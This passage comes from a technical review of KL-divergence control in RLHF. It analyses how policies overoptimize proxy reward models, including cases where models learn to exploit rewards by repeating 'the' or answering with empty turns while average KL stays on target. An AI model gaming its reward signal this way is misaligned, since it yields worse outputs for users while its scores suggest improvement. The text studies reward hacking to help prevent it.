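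In these runs, the policy gained proxy reward without moving further from the reference, but any rise in true reward was too small to measure. The gap between proxy and true reward therefore widened, which is why Gao and colleagues set the KL-penalty coefficient to zero in their other experiments.

Early stopping also worked fairly well when the timing was imprecise. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. If gold reward peaks at update 1,000, KL reaches half its update-1,000 value at about update 707 and twice that value at about update 1,414. According to the fitted curve, stopping anywhere in that range keeps at least 92 per cent of the gain. Finding the range still requires some measure of true reward, as does choosing a KL target.

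This experiment used only constant coefficients. But runs with no penalty and runs with various penalties followed the same curve, so changing β during a run would probably not produce a very different one. If it does not, a controller and a fixed penalty that bring the policy to the same KL leave it about equally overoptimized, as measured by the gold model.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm), which they mostly left at their defaults. They also did not know why PPO's own limit on the size of each update, which slows the growth of KL, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

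Lambert, by contrast, writes in his textbook that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, although the policy may need more training steps to reach that KL. The 2022 results support the claim about extra steps but not the one about overoptimization. At a given KL, the penalised policies had the same gold reward as the others and a larger gap between proxy and gold reward.

### Human judgements of overoptimized summaries

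A gold reward model is a convenient but imperfect way to evaluate policies, and Gao and colleagues note that errors in different reward models may be correlated. Stiennon and colleagues had already run a smaller test with human judges. They trained summarisation policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using a range of fixed KL coefficients. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

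With light optimisation, the summaries improved. With more optimisation, the labellers' preferences fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated. One policy had a KL of 250, which is at least 5 nats per token if its summaries kept to the task's 48-token limit. That is more than ten times the highest rate in the 2019 style tasks.

The human judgments in this test confirm that a fixed β can be too small to prevent overoptimization. The test cannot separate the effect of β from the effect of KL, because the policies reached different KL values only through different values of β. A policy held at 50 nats by a controller might have been better or worse than one that reached 50 nats with a constant β.

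For their main results, Stiennon and colleagues used a fixed KL coefficient of 0.05 and trained for a million episodes. Labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time, even after a correction for length. A suitable fixed coefficient was therefore enough to get good summaries on this task.

Other papers trace the trade-off between reward and KL without an independent measure of quality. For example, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which proposes an alternative to PPO, varied the penalty coefficient for both algorithms and plotted a reward model's score on held-out prompts against the final KL. The two algorithms gave very similar results on Reddit summaries and on a dialogue dataset. Such a plot shows how much reward-model score each algorithm obtains at a given KL, but not whether people would still prefer the outputs.

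### The same KL in models of different sizes

A KL target would be easiest to use if one value suited many models. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found evidence against this while studying a different question. They wanted to know whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty, which would remove the need for a reference policy. Their modified reward was

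r(x,y) − (c/|y|) · log π(y|x),

where c is the entropy coefficient and |y| is the length of the response. The policy earns more for responses to which it gives a low probability. Dividing by length prevents it from increasing the bonus simply by writing more.

Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The training algorithm was RLOO, which, unlike PPO, does not need a separate network to predict future reward. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, judged the results against human-written summaries. With a well-tuned KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, the outcome depended on both the learning rate and the size of the model:

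| Policy size | Learning rate | Outcome with the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁶ | overoptimized at every coefficient |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁷ | stable, better than the starting model |
| 2.8 billion | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | overoptimized at every coefficient, no better than the starting model |
| 6.9 billion | 10⁻⁶ | overoptimized |
| 6.9 billion | 10⁻⁷ | stable |

The entropy bonus probably contributed little to the stable runs, since the smallest model did about as well at 10⁻⁷ with an entropy coefficient of zero. Penalizing high entropy instead of rewarding it prevented overoptimization in the 1-billion-parameter model even at 10⁻⁶. No coefficient that Çağatan and Akgün tried gave stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

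In the entropy-bonus runs, KL from the starting policy grew roughly linearly in the smallest and largest models, without an immediate collapse. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a similar KL coincided with severe overoptimization. A KL target that looked safe on either of the other two models might therefore have held this one well past its peak. This is a reason not to treat a budget such as Sabbaghi and colleagues' 0.3 nats per token as a general limit.

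The comparison is only suggestive. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with a single seed, and they acknowledge that chance may have contributed to the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst. They also did not hold KL-penalised policies at the same KL values, so a controller might have produced a better 2.8-billion-parameter model at the same divergence.

This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size barely moved the peak, because they used the same size of reward model for both policies. Çağatan and Akgün describe the usual practice of building the reward model from the supervised policy, so their three policies probably had three different reward models. That could explain why similar KL values gave such different results.

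The study gives a clearer reason to use some kind of KL penalty. As the policy drifts, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back toward the reference. An entropy bonus does not do this, because the bonus for a response grows as the response becomes less likely. In the entropy runs, the KL between successive versions of the policy kept increasing, even at low learning rates. Tightening PPO's clipping margin to as little as 0.0001 did not prevent this in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. With the KL penalty, the KL between successive versions stayed bounded, though policies could still overoptimize eventually if the coefficient was too small.

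Both a fixed penalty and an adaptive one provide this pull, but the adaptive one may have a slight advantage in much longer runs. Even in the well-tuned runs, KL kept rising slowly after its initial growth. If that continued, a constant β might let the policy drift past its peak, while a controller would raise β to stop it. There is no direct evidence for this advantage, because training remained stable in the runs reported.

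### Limiting the reward instead of the KL

Another approach is to limit the proxy reward directly, since the proxy reward is what stops being informative. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed a way to do this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* and compared it with PPO under the 2019 adaptive KL controller. Of the experiments described here, this is the closest to a test of a KL target, but it has no runs with a fixed β.

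The policy was GPT-2, trained to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Its reward combined two automatic scores, one from METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches the real reply, and one from an intent classifier, which checks whether the reply has the same purpose, such as asking a question. As a substitute for true reward, Moskovitz and colleagues averaged three other measures of overlap and three measures of variety. They chose this evaluation score because it rose and then fell as the policy optimised either reward. They did not intend it as a model of human preferences.

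The researchers first trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and recorded how the evaluation score changed. In a surface fitted to these results, the evaluation score peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. The researchers call such values proxy points, beyond which more proxy reward goes with lower evaluation scores. These proxy points differed from those found for each reward separately because the two rewards were correlated.

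The most successful method, ξ-PPO, minimises KL from the starting model while holding both rewards at their proxy points. Each reward has its own multiplier. If a reward is below its proxy point, its multiplier rises, which gives that reward more weight in training. If the reward is above, the multiplier falls and can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. A related method, μ-PPO, requires each reward to reach its proxy point but allows it to go higher.

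With one reward and perfect optimisation, a reward target and a KL target would select from the same set of policies, because the policy that reaches a given reward with the least KL also has the most reward at that KL. Training is usually incomplete, though, and further training then raises the proxy reward at the same KL under a KL target, but lowers the KL at the same proxy reward under a reward target. If the reward model is unreliable above a certain average score, the reward target is safer, because further training cannot keep raising the average.

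Over five seeds, both ξ-PPO and μ-PPO scored better in evaluation than PPO with the KL controller. Moskovitz and colleagues then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each, and found ξ-PPO more stable. Lowering the reward limits by 10 per cent made the evaluation score improve faster at first but level off at a lower value. Raising them by 10 per cent led the policy to optimise the rewards past the point where they were useful, which hurt performance.

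This is only weak evidence against KL targets. The paper lists only one target for the baseline, 0.5. The baseline also used fixed weights for the two rewards, while ξ-PPO adjusted its weights throughout, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this adjustment produced much of the improvement. To keep the comparison fair, they chose the baseline's weights from ten initial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points.

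The controller also had few updates in which to adjust β. The main runs processed 128,000 steps in batches of 1,280, which gives 100 updates. The code was based on RL4LMs, so the controller probably used that library's gain of 0.1, which limits the change in β to 2 per cent per update. With that limit, β started at 0.2 and could only have reached values between about 0.027 and 1.4. If holding KL at the target of 0.5 required a β outside that range, the controller could not have done it.

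Another variant, All-PPO, kept the KL target of 0.5 and added upper limits on both rewards. It performed worse than the other constrained methods, so combining the two kinds of limit is not always better than using one. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the result to unstable optimisation.

Finding reward limits takes extra runs and some access to the true measure of quality. To reduce the total training needed, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the limits during a single run, using occasional evaluations to decide where to move them. This search reached strong performance with much less training, although the range of achievable limits was small enough to make it fairly easy. A KL controller could likewise use periodic evaluations to raise or lower its target. Unlike the 2019 rule, it would then respond to signs of overoptimization.

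### Does true reward depend on KL alone?

If true reward depends mainly on KL, a well-placed target works like early stopping but lets training continue without moving the policy past the peak. A badly placed target can do worse than a fixed penalty. Suppose the best KL is 10 nats and a fixed β would settle at 12, where the policy keeps over 99 per cent of the peak gain on the fitted curve. A controller with a target of 40 would keep lowering β until the policy reached 40 nats, where it keeps only 61 per cent.

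Gao and colleagues' penalty experiment supports this simple picture for one policy, one reward model and one algorithm. Their curve also fits results from direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The curve fit the relation between KL and win rate with half the typical error of a quadratic.

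But policies with the same KL can differ a great deal if they were optimized by different methods. Besides PPO, Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. PPO took far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to reach overoptimization. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize.

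Whether KL or proxy reward better predicts gold reward depends on what is being compared. Across different KL coefficients, gold reward followed KL and the proxy was misleading. Between PPO and best-of-n, the proxy was the more consistent predictor, though PPO eventually reached a higher gold reward. A limit on either KL or proxy reward may need to be reset when the training method changes.

Changing the training objective can also change the win rate a policy achieves at a given KL, as a length correction did in the study of direct alignment algorithms. The correction did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse. Policies with small KL budgets also relied more on simple features such as length. A tight KL target limits how much the policy changes, but the policy may still change in ways that exploit a crude feature the reward model overvalues.

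*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) offers an explanation for such differences. It argues that a reward model stays reliable much further from the reference policy in some directions than in others, so no single KL value marks the edge of the reliable region. Its method, BSPO, models the distribution that produced the reward model's training responses and uses this to recognise which new responses are familiar. In a comparison with KL penalties at several coefficients, gold reward rose consistently under the penalties only at small distances, while BSPO avoided overoptimization at larger ones.

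Fine-tuning the reward model not to overestimate unfamiliar responses has a similar effect. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained with the ordinary proxy reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. After the proxy was fine-tuned to be pessimistic, a policy performed well despite a large KL. A KL target chosen for the ordinary proxy would have held that policy too close to the reference model.

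*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as a problem of distribution shift, a change in the data between training and use. Even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that cannot exactly represent human preferences learns the best approximation for the reference policy's responses, and a different approximation may be best for the trained policy's responses. KL measures how far the distribution has shifted, but the damage depends on how wrong the reward model is about the responses that have become more common.

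Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model instead of constraining the policy. They periodically retrain it on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to produce. Each pair's weight is the product of the policy-to-reference probability ratios of its two responses. The method requires no new labels and significantly outperformed standard methods in the paper's tests on summarisation and chat.

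KL control could still help such a correction work. If the policy has made both responses in a pair more probable by 6 nats, the pair's weight is e¹², or about 160,000. A few such pairs could outweigh all the others, and the paper's bound on the reward model's error grows with the largest weight. Reducing extreme weights makes the estimate less noisy but adds some bias. Limiting the policy's drift helps prevent extreme weights.

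There is less evidence about training time. In Gao and colleagues' penalised runs, gold reward converged and then stayed level instead of declining. In Moskovitz and colleagues' longer runs, PPO with a KL target was less stable than the method with reward limits. Slow adjustment of β or an unsuitable target could explain this instability, so it does not prove that quality falls while KL stays constant. It is still a good reason to keep evaluating a policy after its KL curve has flattened.

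### What a controller still offers

A fair defense of adaptive control is that Ziegler and colleagues introduced it to make runs comparable, not to find the peak of true reward. Gao and colleagues' results give more reason to do this, because they suggest that two runs can differ in true reward just because they differ in KL.

Comparing policies at a single KL can still mislead when their reward models differ. Two policies might look equally good at 20 nats, but at 80 nats the one trained against a small reward model might already be past its peak while the one trained against a larger model is still improving. Training each at several KL targets would show the difference, and a controller makes it much easier to match KL values across those runs.

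Consistency between seeds probably matters more for measurement than for the quality of the policy. If the best KL is 10 nats and two seeds with the same fixed β finish at 6 and 14, both still achieve over 97 per cent of the maximum gain on the fitted curve. A controller that brought them both to 10 would make them easier to compare but only slightly better.

A controller protects quality more when the reward scale changes. In the previous section's example, doubling the scores quadrupled the KL under a fixed β. On the fitted curve, a policy at its peak would lose 39 per cent of its gain from that increase, and a controller would recover the loss. This works only if the peak stays at the same KL. A new reward model may change both the scale and the peak, and the controller can correct only for the scale.

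Çağatan and Akgün found that KL-penalised training was sensitive to the penalty coefficient β. Adaptive control also reduces the need to find the right β, although the starting value of β can still affect a short run, as it may have done in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiment. The KL target must itself be chosen with a sweep, but the chosen target remains usable if the same reward is rescaled.

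## Why can a few outputs exploit the reward model while average KL stays on target?

A KL target limits only an average, the mean log-ratio of the policy's responses. A response that the policy gives once in a hundred attempts adds a hundredth of its log-ratio to that mean and a hundredth of its score to the average proxy reward. Because the log-ratio is a logarithm, it stays modest even for responses that the reference would almost never produce, but the score has no similar limit. If the reward model gives a strange response an enormous score, the policy can earn a large average reward from it while the KL barely changes.

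### What a rare output costs

Suppose the reference gives a certain response a probability of q. The policy copies the reference most of the time, but with probability α it gives that response instead. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the exact KL for this policy. When q is much smaller than α, it simplifies to

KL ≈ α · log(α/q) + (1 − α) · log(1 − α).

The first term is the rare response's log-ratio multiplied by the probability that the policy gives it. The second term is negative because every other response becomes slightly less likely than it was. It lowers the KL by at most α nats, so for small α the KL is about α · log(α/q).

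Take q = e⁻⁴⁰, or about four chances in a billion billion. A policy that gives this response 1 per cent of the time has made it more than 10¹⁵ times as likely, which is a log-ratio of 35.4 nats. The KL is only 0.34. Other cases, in nats:

| Reference probability q | Used 0.1% of the time | Used 1% of the time | Used 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| e⁻²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| e⁻⁴⁰ | 0.03 | 0.34 | 3.7 |
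| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.09 | 0.94 | 9.7 |

With an average KL target of 6 nats, a policy that changes nothing else can give a response that has probability e⁻⁴⁰ under the reference model about 16 per cent of the time. If useful changes to its other responses already use 5 nats, it can still give that response about 3 per cent of the time.

The formula also works for a group of responses, such as all those that repeat one word fifty times. Then q is the group's total probability under the reference, and the policy must keep the relative probabilities of responses within the group unchanged. It is usually better to apply the formula to a group, because any single response of ordinary length is improbable. For example, an unremarkable 24-token continuation with a surprisal of 2 nats per token has a probability of e⁻⁴⁸.

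If the policy produces a rare response with probability α and the reference model produces it with probability q, a score of R adds about α · R to the average reward and roughly α · log(1/q) nats to the KL. At the optimum, β is the reward gained per additional nat, so exploiting the response improves the objective roughly when R exceeds β · log(1/q). In the normal model from the fourth section, a 6-nat target corresponds to a β of 0.29. An exploit with q = e⁻⁴⁰ then has to score at least 12 standard deviations above the reference average, or about 13 if the calculation includes the reward lost from the responses it displaces.

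### Two other ways to spend six nats

The drift can also concentrate on a few prompts. With a target of 6 nats, the average is still on target if 1 per cent of prompts have a KL of 300 nats and the rest have about 3. On a 24-token continuation, 300 nats is 12.5 per token, and the text is probably gibberish. On a 500-token answer it is 0.6 per token, and the text might still read well. In both cases, the KL on the affected prompts is 50 times the target.

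The policy can also exploit the reward model without any response having an unusual log-ratio. Suppose the reference answers a prompt with a certain stock reply 0.25 per cent of the time, and the policy learns to give that reply every time. Every response then has a log-ratio of ln 400, or about 6 nats, which puts the policy on target. But the policy no longer gives any of the reference's other replies, and the one it kept is the one the reward model scores highest, which may not be good.

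This last case is also much easier to find during training. A reply that the reference model gives once in 400 attempts would appear two or three times in a batch of 1,024 if it suited every prompt. A response with a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ would almost certainly not appear in 2 million samples. Training could reach it only through a series of intermediate responses, each scoring higher than the last and each likely enough to be sampled once the policy has learned the one before. The KL formula shows that the exploit can fit within a KL target, but not that a policy will learn it.

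### Paying once for a lasting change

In a long conversation, a policy can change its behaviour with little added KL, because a language model tends to continue whatever pattern it sees. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested this with a strict KL budget in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the open language model Mixtral as the reference. Mixtral also played the student. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

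They first tried a constant penalty per token. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a set KL for the episode, and trained policies with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. This is a tighter restraint than an adaptive controller, which can overshoot its target.

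When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the policy learned to say nothing. An empty teacher turn tended to bring an empty student turn, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Since silence takes few tokens, the policy could fit many such rewards into one episode. Starting the silence added a lot of KL divergence, because Mixtral gave an empty reply a low probability at first. After a few empty turns, Mixtral gave further ones a high probability, so continuing added almost none. With 10 nats, the policy could not force silence every time, but it used most of its KL allowance trying. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat policy's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and above the 20-nat policy's in 89 per cent.

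Suppose the reference model behaves as if, with probability w, it will follow some pattern for the rest of the conversation. A policy that always follows the pattern then has a total KL of at most log(1/w), however long the conversation lasts. A limit of ten nats therefore permits any pattern with a w of at least 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They conclude that this pattern is more likely under Mixtral than among real people, because a model trained to predict people must assign some probability to simple behaviour absent from its training data.

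Their theoretical result generalises this to an idealised predictor that weighs every computable explanation of its data. When something simple but unprecedented happens, some policy can get nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence that doesn't depend on how long it then acts. This is because the predictor must give some weight to the explanation "people behave as usual until this event, then do something else", which no past data contradict. Real language models are not predictors of this kind, and Cohen and colleagues present the experiment as evidence for parts of the argument, not for the theorem.

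Longer episodes with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter episodes when the budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. A low KL per token can therefore just mean that the policy incurred the KL from its change in behaviour early in the episode, so Cohen and colleagues recommend considering total KL.

### When the reward has a heavy tail

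All the examples so far have a fixed exploit with a fixed score. Kwa and colleagues ask what happens when rarer outputs can always score higher. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward (which they call utility) and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the reference model.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a score x, written F̄(x), eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(ax) · F̄(x) goes to infinity for every a > 0. The improbability of exceeding x, which is log(1/F̄(x)) nats, therefore becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of x, so the policy gets more reward per nat as it moves further into the tail.

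Theorem 1 in *Catastrophic Goodhart* states the consequence. For any heavy-tailed reference distribution, any large number M and any small number ε, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL from the reference below ε. The proof constructs one:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c.
2. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, keeping their proportions to each other, and scale down everything below t to make room.
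3. The mean rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the probability now has scores above t.
4. The cost is at most about (c/t) · log(1/F̄(t)), which goes to zero as t grows because log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t.

A numerical example shows how much depends on the tail. Moving a probability of 5/t beyond t raises the average score by about 5 or more in each column below. The costs are in nats:

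| Threshold t | F̄(t) = t⁻² | F̄(t) = e^(−√t) | F̄(t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 4.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 4.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 5.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.0006 | 0.02 | 5.00 |

With the t⁻² tail, the same gain in reward requires less KL divergence as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 1,000, the policy produces an extreme response once in 200 attempts, which adds 0.04 nats, far too little to notice against a target of 6. With the exponential tail, the required divergence stays near 5 nats however high the threshold is, because each additional unit of score lowers the log-probability of reaching it under the reference model by one nat.

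*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example with a tail of the middle kind. From n random scores, a selector picks the largest with probability ε and otherwise picks one at random. A KL divergence measures how much its choice depends on the scores, and the exact expression is the same as Kwa and colleagues', with 1/n for q and ε for α. Suppose the tail is e^(−√x) and ε is 1/ln n. With a million scores, the selector takes the largest 7 per cent of the time, and the average score it picks is at least 14. With a trillion, it takes the largest less than 4 per cent of the time, but the average is at least 28. The divergence is below 1 nat in both cases and stays below 1 nat for any larger n, while the average grows without limit.

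Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to KL being an average under the new policy, so it need not rise in proportion to a rare shift into the tail. Rényi divergences, a related family that gives more weight to large probability ratios, do limit the average reward for the tails the researchers study.

### From scores to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers, and Theorem 3 extends it to policies that write text, as in RLHF. If the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

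The construction multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL between the policies equals the KL between their score distributions, and Theorem 1 applies. A language model generates responses one token at a time, and it can represent the resulting policy because the probabilities of complete responses determine the probability of each next token.

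Theorem 2 shows that when the tail is not heavy, a limit on KL also limits the mean, which returns to the reference's mean as KL goes to zero. For scores with the tail e⁻ᵗ, whose reference mean is 1, no policy within 6 nats of the reference can average more than about 9.2. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a tighter limit for scores whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Average reward can then rise by at most √(2σ² · KL), where σ measures the spread of scores under the reference. At 6 nats this is 3.46σ, exactly what the best policy achieves in the normal model. The limit depends only on the reference and the reward, so no training algorithm can beat it.

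Mroueh gives a similar limit of B√(2 · KL) on the gain when scores stay between −B and B. At 6 nats this limit is 3.46B, but the gain can never exceed 2B anyway, so the limit is informative only below 2 nats.

Together, Theorems 2 and 3 describe what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL close to zero. The small KL keeps their utility close to the reference's. Training can therefore greatly raise the reward model's scores without making the responses better on average.

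These theorems prove that such policies exist, but they don't show that PPO will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a constant β, KL and reward are more likely to grow together, which could still let utility rise. They also point out that a model with a limited context length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The problem can still arise in practice if scores rise faster than outputs become improbable over the range that a policy can reach. Kwa and colleagues' own measurements, taken up in the next section, mostly suggest that real reward models have light tails.

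### When true reward still grows

Light tails alone do not guarantee a good result. Theorem 4 also requires the error to be independent of utility. If the two are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the utility of the best policy for each β grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The normal model shows why independence helps. Suppose utility and error are independent and normal, with equal variance. For any β, half of the best policy's gain in proxy reward then comes from real utility and half from error. At 6 nats, the gain is 3.46, with 1.73 from each. The reward model overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but more optimisation never makes the responses worse.

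In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward instead peaked and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on utility, in that responses with large errors may tend to have features people dislike. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

Independence is surprisingly hard to replace with a weaker condition. Requiring only that errors average to zero at every level of utility is not enough, as Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample in which utility has a standard normal distribution. Middling responses, those within one standard deviation of the mean, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The reward model is then unbiased everywhere and perfect on very good and very bad responses, but selecting for ever higher scores brings average utility back to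 zero. Extreme scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, because those errors have a wider spread than utility.

That example uses a simpler form of optimisation, which keeps only responses that score above a threshold. Theorems 5 and 6 cover this method for independent errors. As the threshold rises, average utility returns to its starting value if the error tail is heavy enough, but grows without limit if the tail is light enough.

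Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 draws. In all but one of the error distributions, utility had twice the standard deviation of the error, so most of the variation in ordinary scores came from utility. Utility kept rising when the errors were normal, but with moderately heavy tails it usually rose at first and began to fall after 100 to 1,000 draws. That range corresponds to a KL of about 3.6 to 5.9 nats under the best-of-n formula. These values are not safe limits for RLHF, because the scores came from chosen distributions rather than language models, but the simulations do show that heavy-tailed error can reduce utility without extreme optimisation.

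### What a KL target does to an exploit

Kwa and colleagues apply their results to the practice of adjusting β to hold a finite KL, and cite the 2019 controller. They prove part of their argument. If utility is light-tailed, Theorem 2 implies that holding KL at a finite value also puts a finite ceiling on average utility. This ceiling exists even with a perfect reward model, so it is not a flaw specific to controllers.

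For the other part, they only "think" it likely that utility will end up near zero. They imagine a policy with three adjustable quantities: the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme its exploits are. Because KL is fixed, the policy can make its exploits more extreme only by saving nats elsewhere, either by exploiting less often or by letting its ordinary responses get worse. Once the proxy reward is large, lowering the quality of ordinary responses loses much less of it.

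Suppose scores have the t⁻² tail, total KL is held at 6 nats, and 10 per cent of responses are exploits that score 1,000. The other responses follow the normal model and average 3.31. Raising the exploit score to 10,000 uses another 0.46 nats, which the policy can offset in two ways. If it exploits less often, the frequency falls to about 5.6 per cent and exploits add roughly 560 to the average reward. If it lowers the quality of its ordinary responses instead, their average falls from 3.31 to 3.16 and exploits add 1,000. The second option raises the proxy reward by about 440 more than the first, and the 0.15 loss in quality is trivial by comparison. The same choice recurs at an exploit score of 100,000, and quality falls a little further each time.

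The weak point of this argument is that extreme exploits can require very little KL divergence. A policy could use 0.04 nats on responses scoring above 1,000, as in the tail table, and the remaining 5.96 nats on real improvements. It would keep more than 99 per cent of the achievable quality and still have a far higher proxy reward than a policy that doesn't exploit the reward model. The theorems don't rule this out. Whether training stops there or keeps giving up quality for more extreme exploits depends on which changes it finds first and how high the reward model's scores go.

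When only one exploit is available, the best policy at 6 nats has an exact solution. Let the exploit have a reference probability of e⁻⁴⁰ and no true value, and let ordinary scores be normal, with a standard deviation of 1, and accurate:

| Exploit's score | Share of responses | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 13 | 3% | 3.48 | 3.11 |
| 15 | 7% | 3.58 | 2.56 |
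| 20 | 11% | 4.06 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 15% | 8.38 | 0.65 |

Every row has the same KL. At a score of 15, the policy loses a quarter of its true reward while the proxy rises by only 0.12. At 50, it loses four-fifths. A KL of 6 nats limits the exploit's share to 16 per cent, and because the total is fixed, any more KL used on the exploit leaves less for the ordinary responses. This supports Kwa and colleagues' suspicion without requiring a heavy tail, though it assumes that training finds the exploit and reaches the optimum.

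The calculation also shows an advantage of a KL target, which is that it limits how often a policy can use an improbable exploit. With β fixed at 0.29 and an exploit that scores 15, the best policy would produce the exploit more than 99 per cent of the time, and its KL would be about 40 nats. A controller would raise β to about 0.36 and keep the exploit to 7 per cent of responses. However, the target doesn't limit how bad the exploit is, and the higher β also pulls everything else the policy has learned back towards the reference model.

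### One number per batch

The 2019 controller uses only the average log-ratio of each batch. Suppose the policy produces the exploit, which has probability e⁻⁴⁰ under the reference model, once in a thousand responses. A batch of 1,024 then contains about one, with a log-ratio of 33 nats, which adds 0.03 nats to the average. Sampling noise in a batch of that size is about 0.11 nats, so the controller cannot distinguish the exploit's effect from noise.

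If the exploit spreads to 1 per cent of responses, the average rises by about a third of a nat. The controller responds exactly as it would if every response had drifted by that amount. It raises β for the whole batch, which penalises useful changes as well as the exploit. It stops raising β once the average is back at 6, whatever mixture of responses produced that figure. Drift concentrated on a few prompts would at least make the average vary between batches, because some batches contain more of those prompts than others. With 1 per cent of prompts at 300 nats, the average would vary by about 0.9 nats, but the controller would treat this variation as noise.

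The controller lowers β whenever average KL is below the target of 6 nats, even if a few responses already have log-ratios of 33. This reduces the penalty most for the responses with the largest log-ratios. With an exploit that scores 15, the optimal policy has a KL of 6 nats when β is 0.36. Lowering β by just 5 per cent, which takes three updates at the maximum rate, moves the optimum to about 14 nats and raises the exploit's share from 7 per cent to 30. Training would take time to reach that optimum, and the controller would raise β once KL passed the target. But if the controller has lowered β too far during the early climb in KL, as in the second section's example, the policy may find such an exploit when there is almost no penalty.

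Kwa and colleagues tested an adaptive controller on a deliberately flawed reward. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, by PPO with a KL target of 0.5 and responses of up to 256 tokens. They treated the score from an ordinary reward model as true utility, then created a proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the responses were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later responses used "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

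Here the reward rises with each extra "the", so intermediate responses can lead the policy to the exploit, which is not true of an isolated exploit. Repetition may also add little KL once it starts, as silence did in Cohen and colleagues' conversations. And if the controller changed β by at most 2 per cent per update, matching a billionfold rise in reward would have taken more than 1,000 updates. Kwa and colleagues do not report the run's KL, so it isn't clear whether the exploit stayed within the target or the controller failed to hold KL there. They do not claim that the result is inevitable, and they note that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

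People can look at more than the average KL. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one reader objected to the claim that an exploiting policy could be impossible to tell from the reference. The reader argued that training has to sample an exploit to learn it, and that a score large enough to change the policy despite being rare should be easy to spot as an outlier. The person who replied accepted this and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining worry was that future systems might use an exploit in situations they did not encounter in training, or learn in ways that people cannot inspect. The objection seems right for present-day RLHF, because the evidence is in the training data even though the controller's average obscures it.

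### Close to the reference, far from the intent

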